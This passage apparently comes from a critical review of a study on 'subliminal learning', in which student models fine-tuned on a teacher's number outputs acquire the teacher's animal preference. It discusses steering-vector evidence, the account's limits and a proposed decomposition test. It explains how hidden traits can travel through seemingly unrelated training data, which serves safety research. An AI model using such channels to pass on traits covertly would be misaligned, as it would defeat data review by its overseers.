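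The account also makes predictions that held up, which is a harder test than explaining a result after seeing it. Blank and colleagues found across 16 animals that a teacher vector's ability to steer the original model predicted how well the student would learn the preference, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Subliminal learning did not occur for the four animals whose vectors had no steering effect.

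The paper does not claim that the vector explains the whole effect. In Qwen, adding the vector produced less of the cat preference than fine-tuning did, and removing it left some of the preference in place. The effect appeared with LoRA in three models but not with full fine-tuning.

The main experiments don't test rival directions jointly. Such a test is especially important here because the student vector is the average of everything fine-tuning changed at that layer. Suppose that fine-tuning raised a cat feature by 3 units and an unrelated number-format feature by 4, along perpendicular directions. The student vector would point along (3, 4), and resetting the reading along it would return both features to their base averages. The measured effect would be the joint effect of both features, reported as the effect of one vector.

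The student vector closely matches the teacher vector, so much of it probably concerns the trait. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt had an alignment of only about 0.1. To find out how much of the effect comes from the part that concerns the trait, a researcher could split the student vector into a component along the teacher vector and a perpendicular remainder, then reset each separately and both together.
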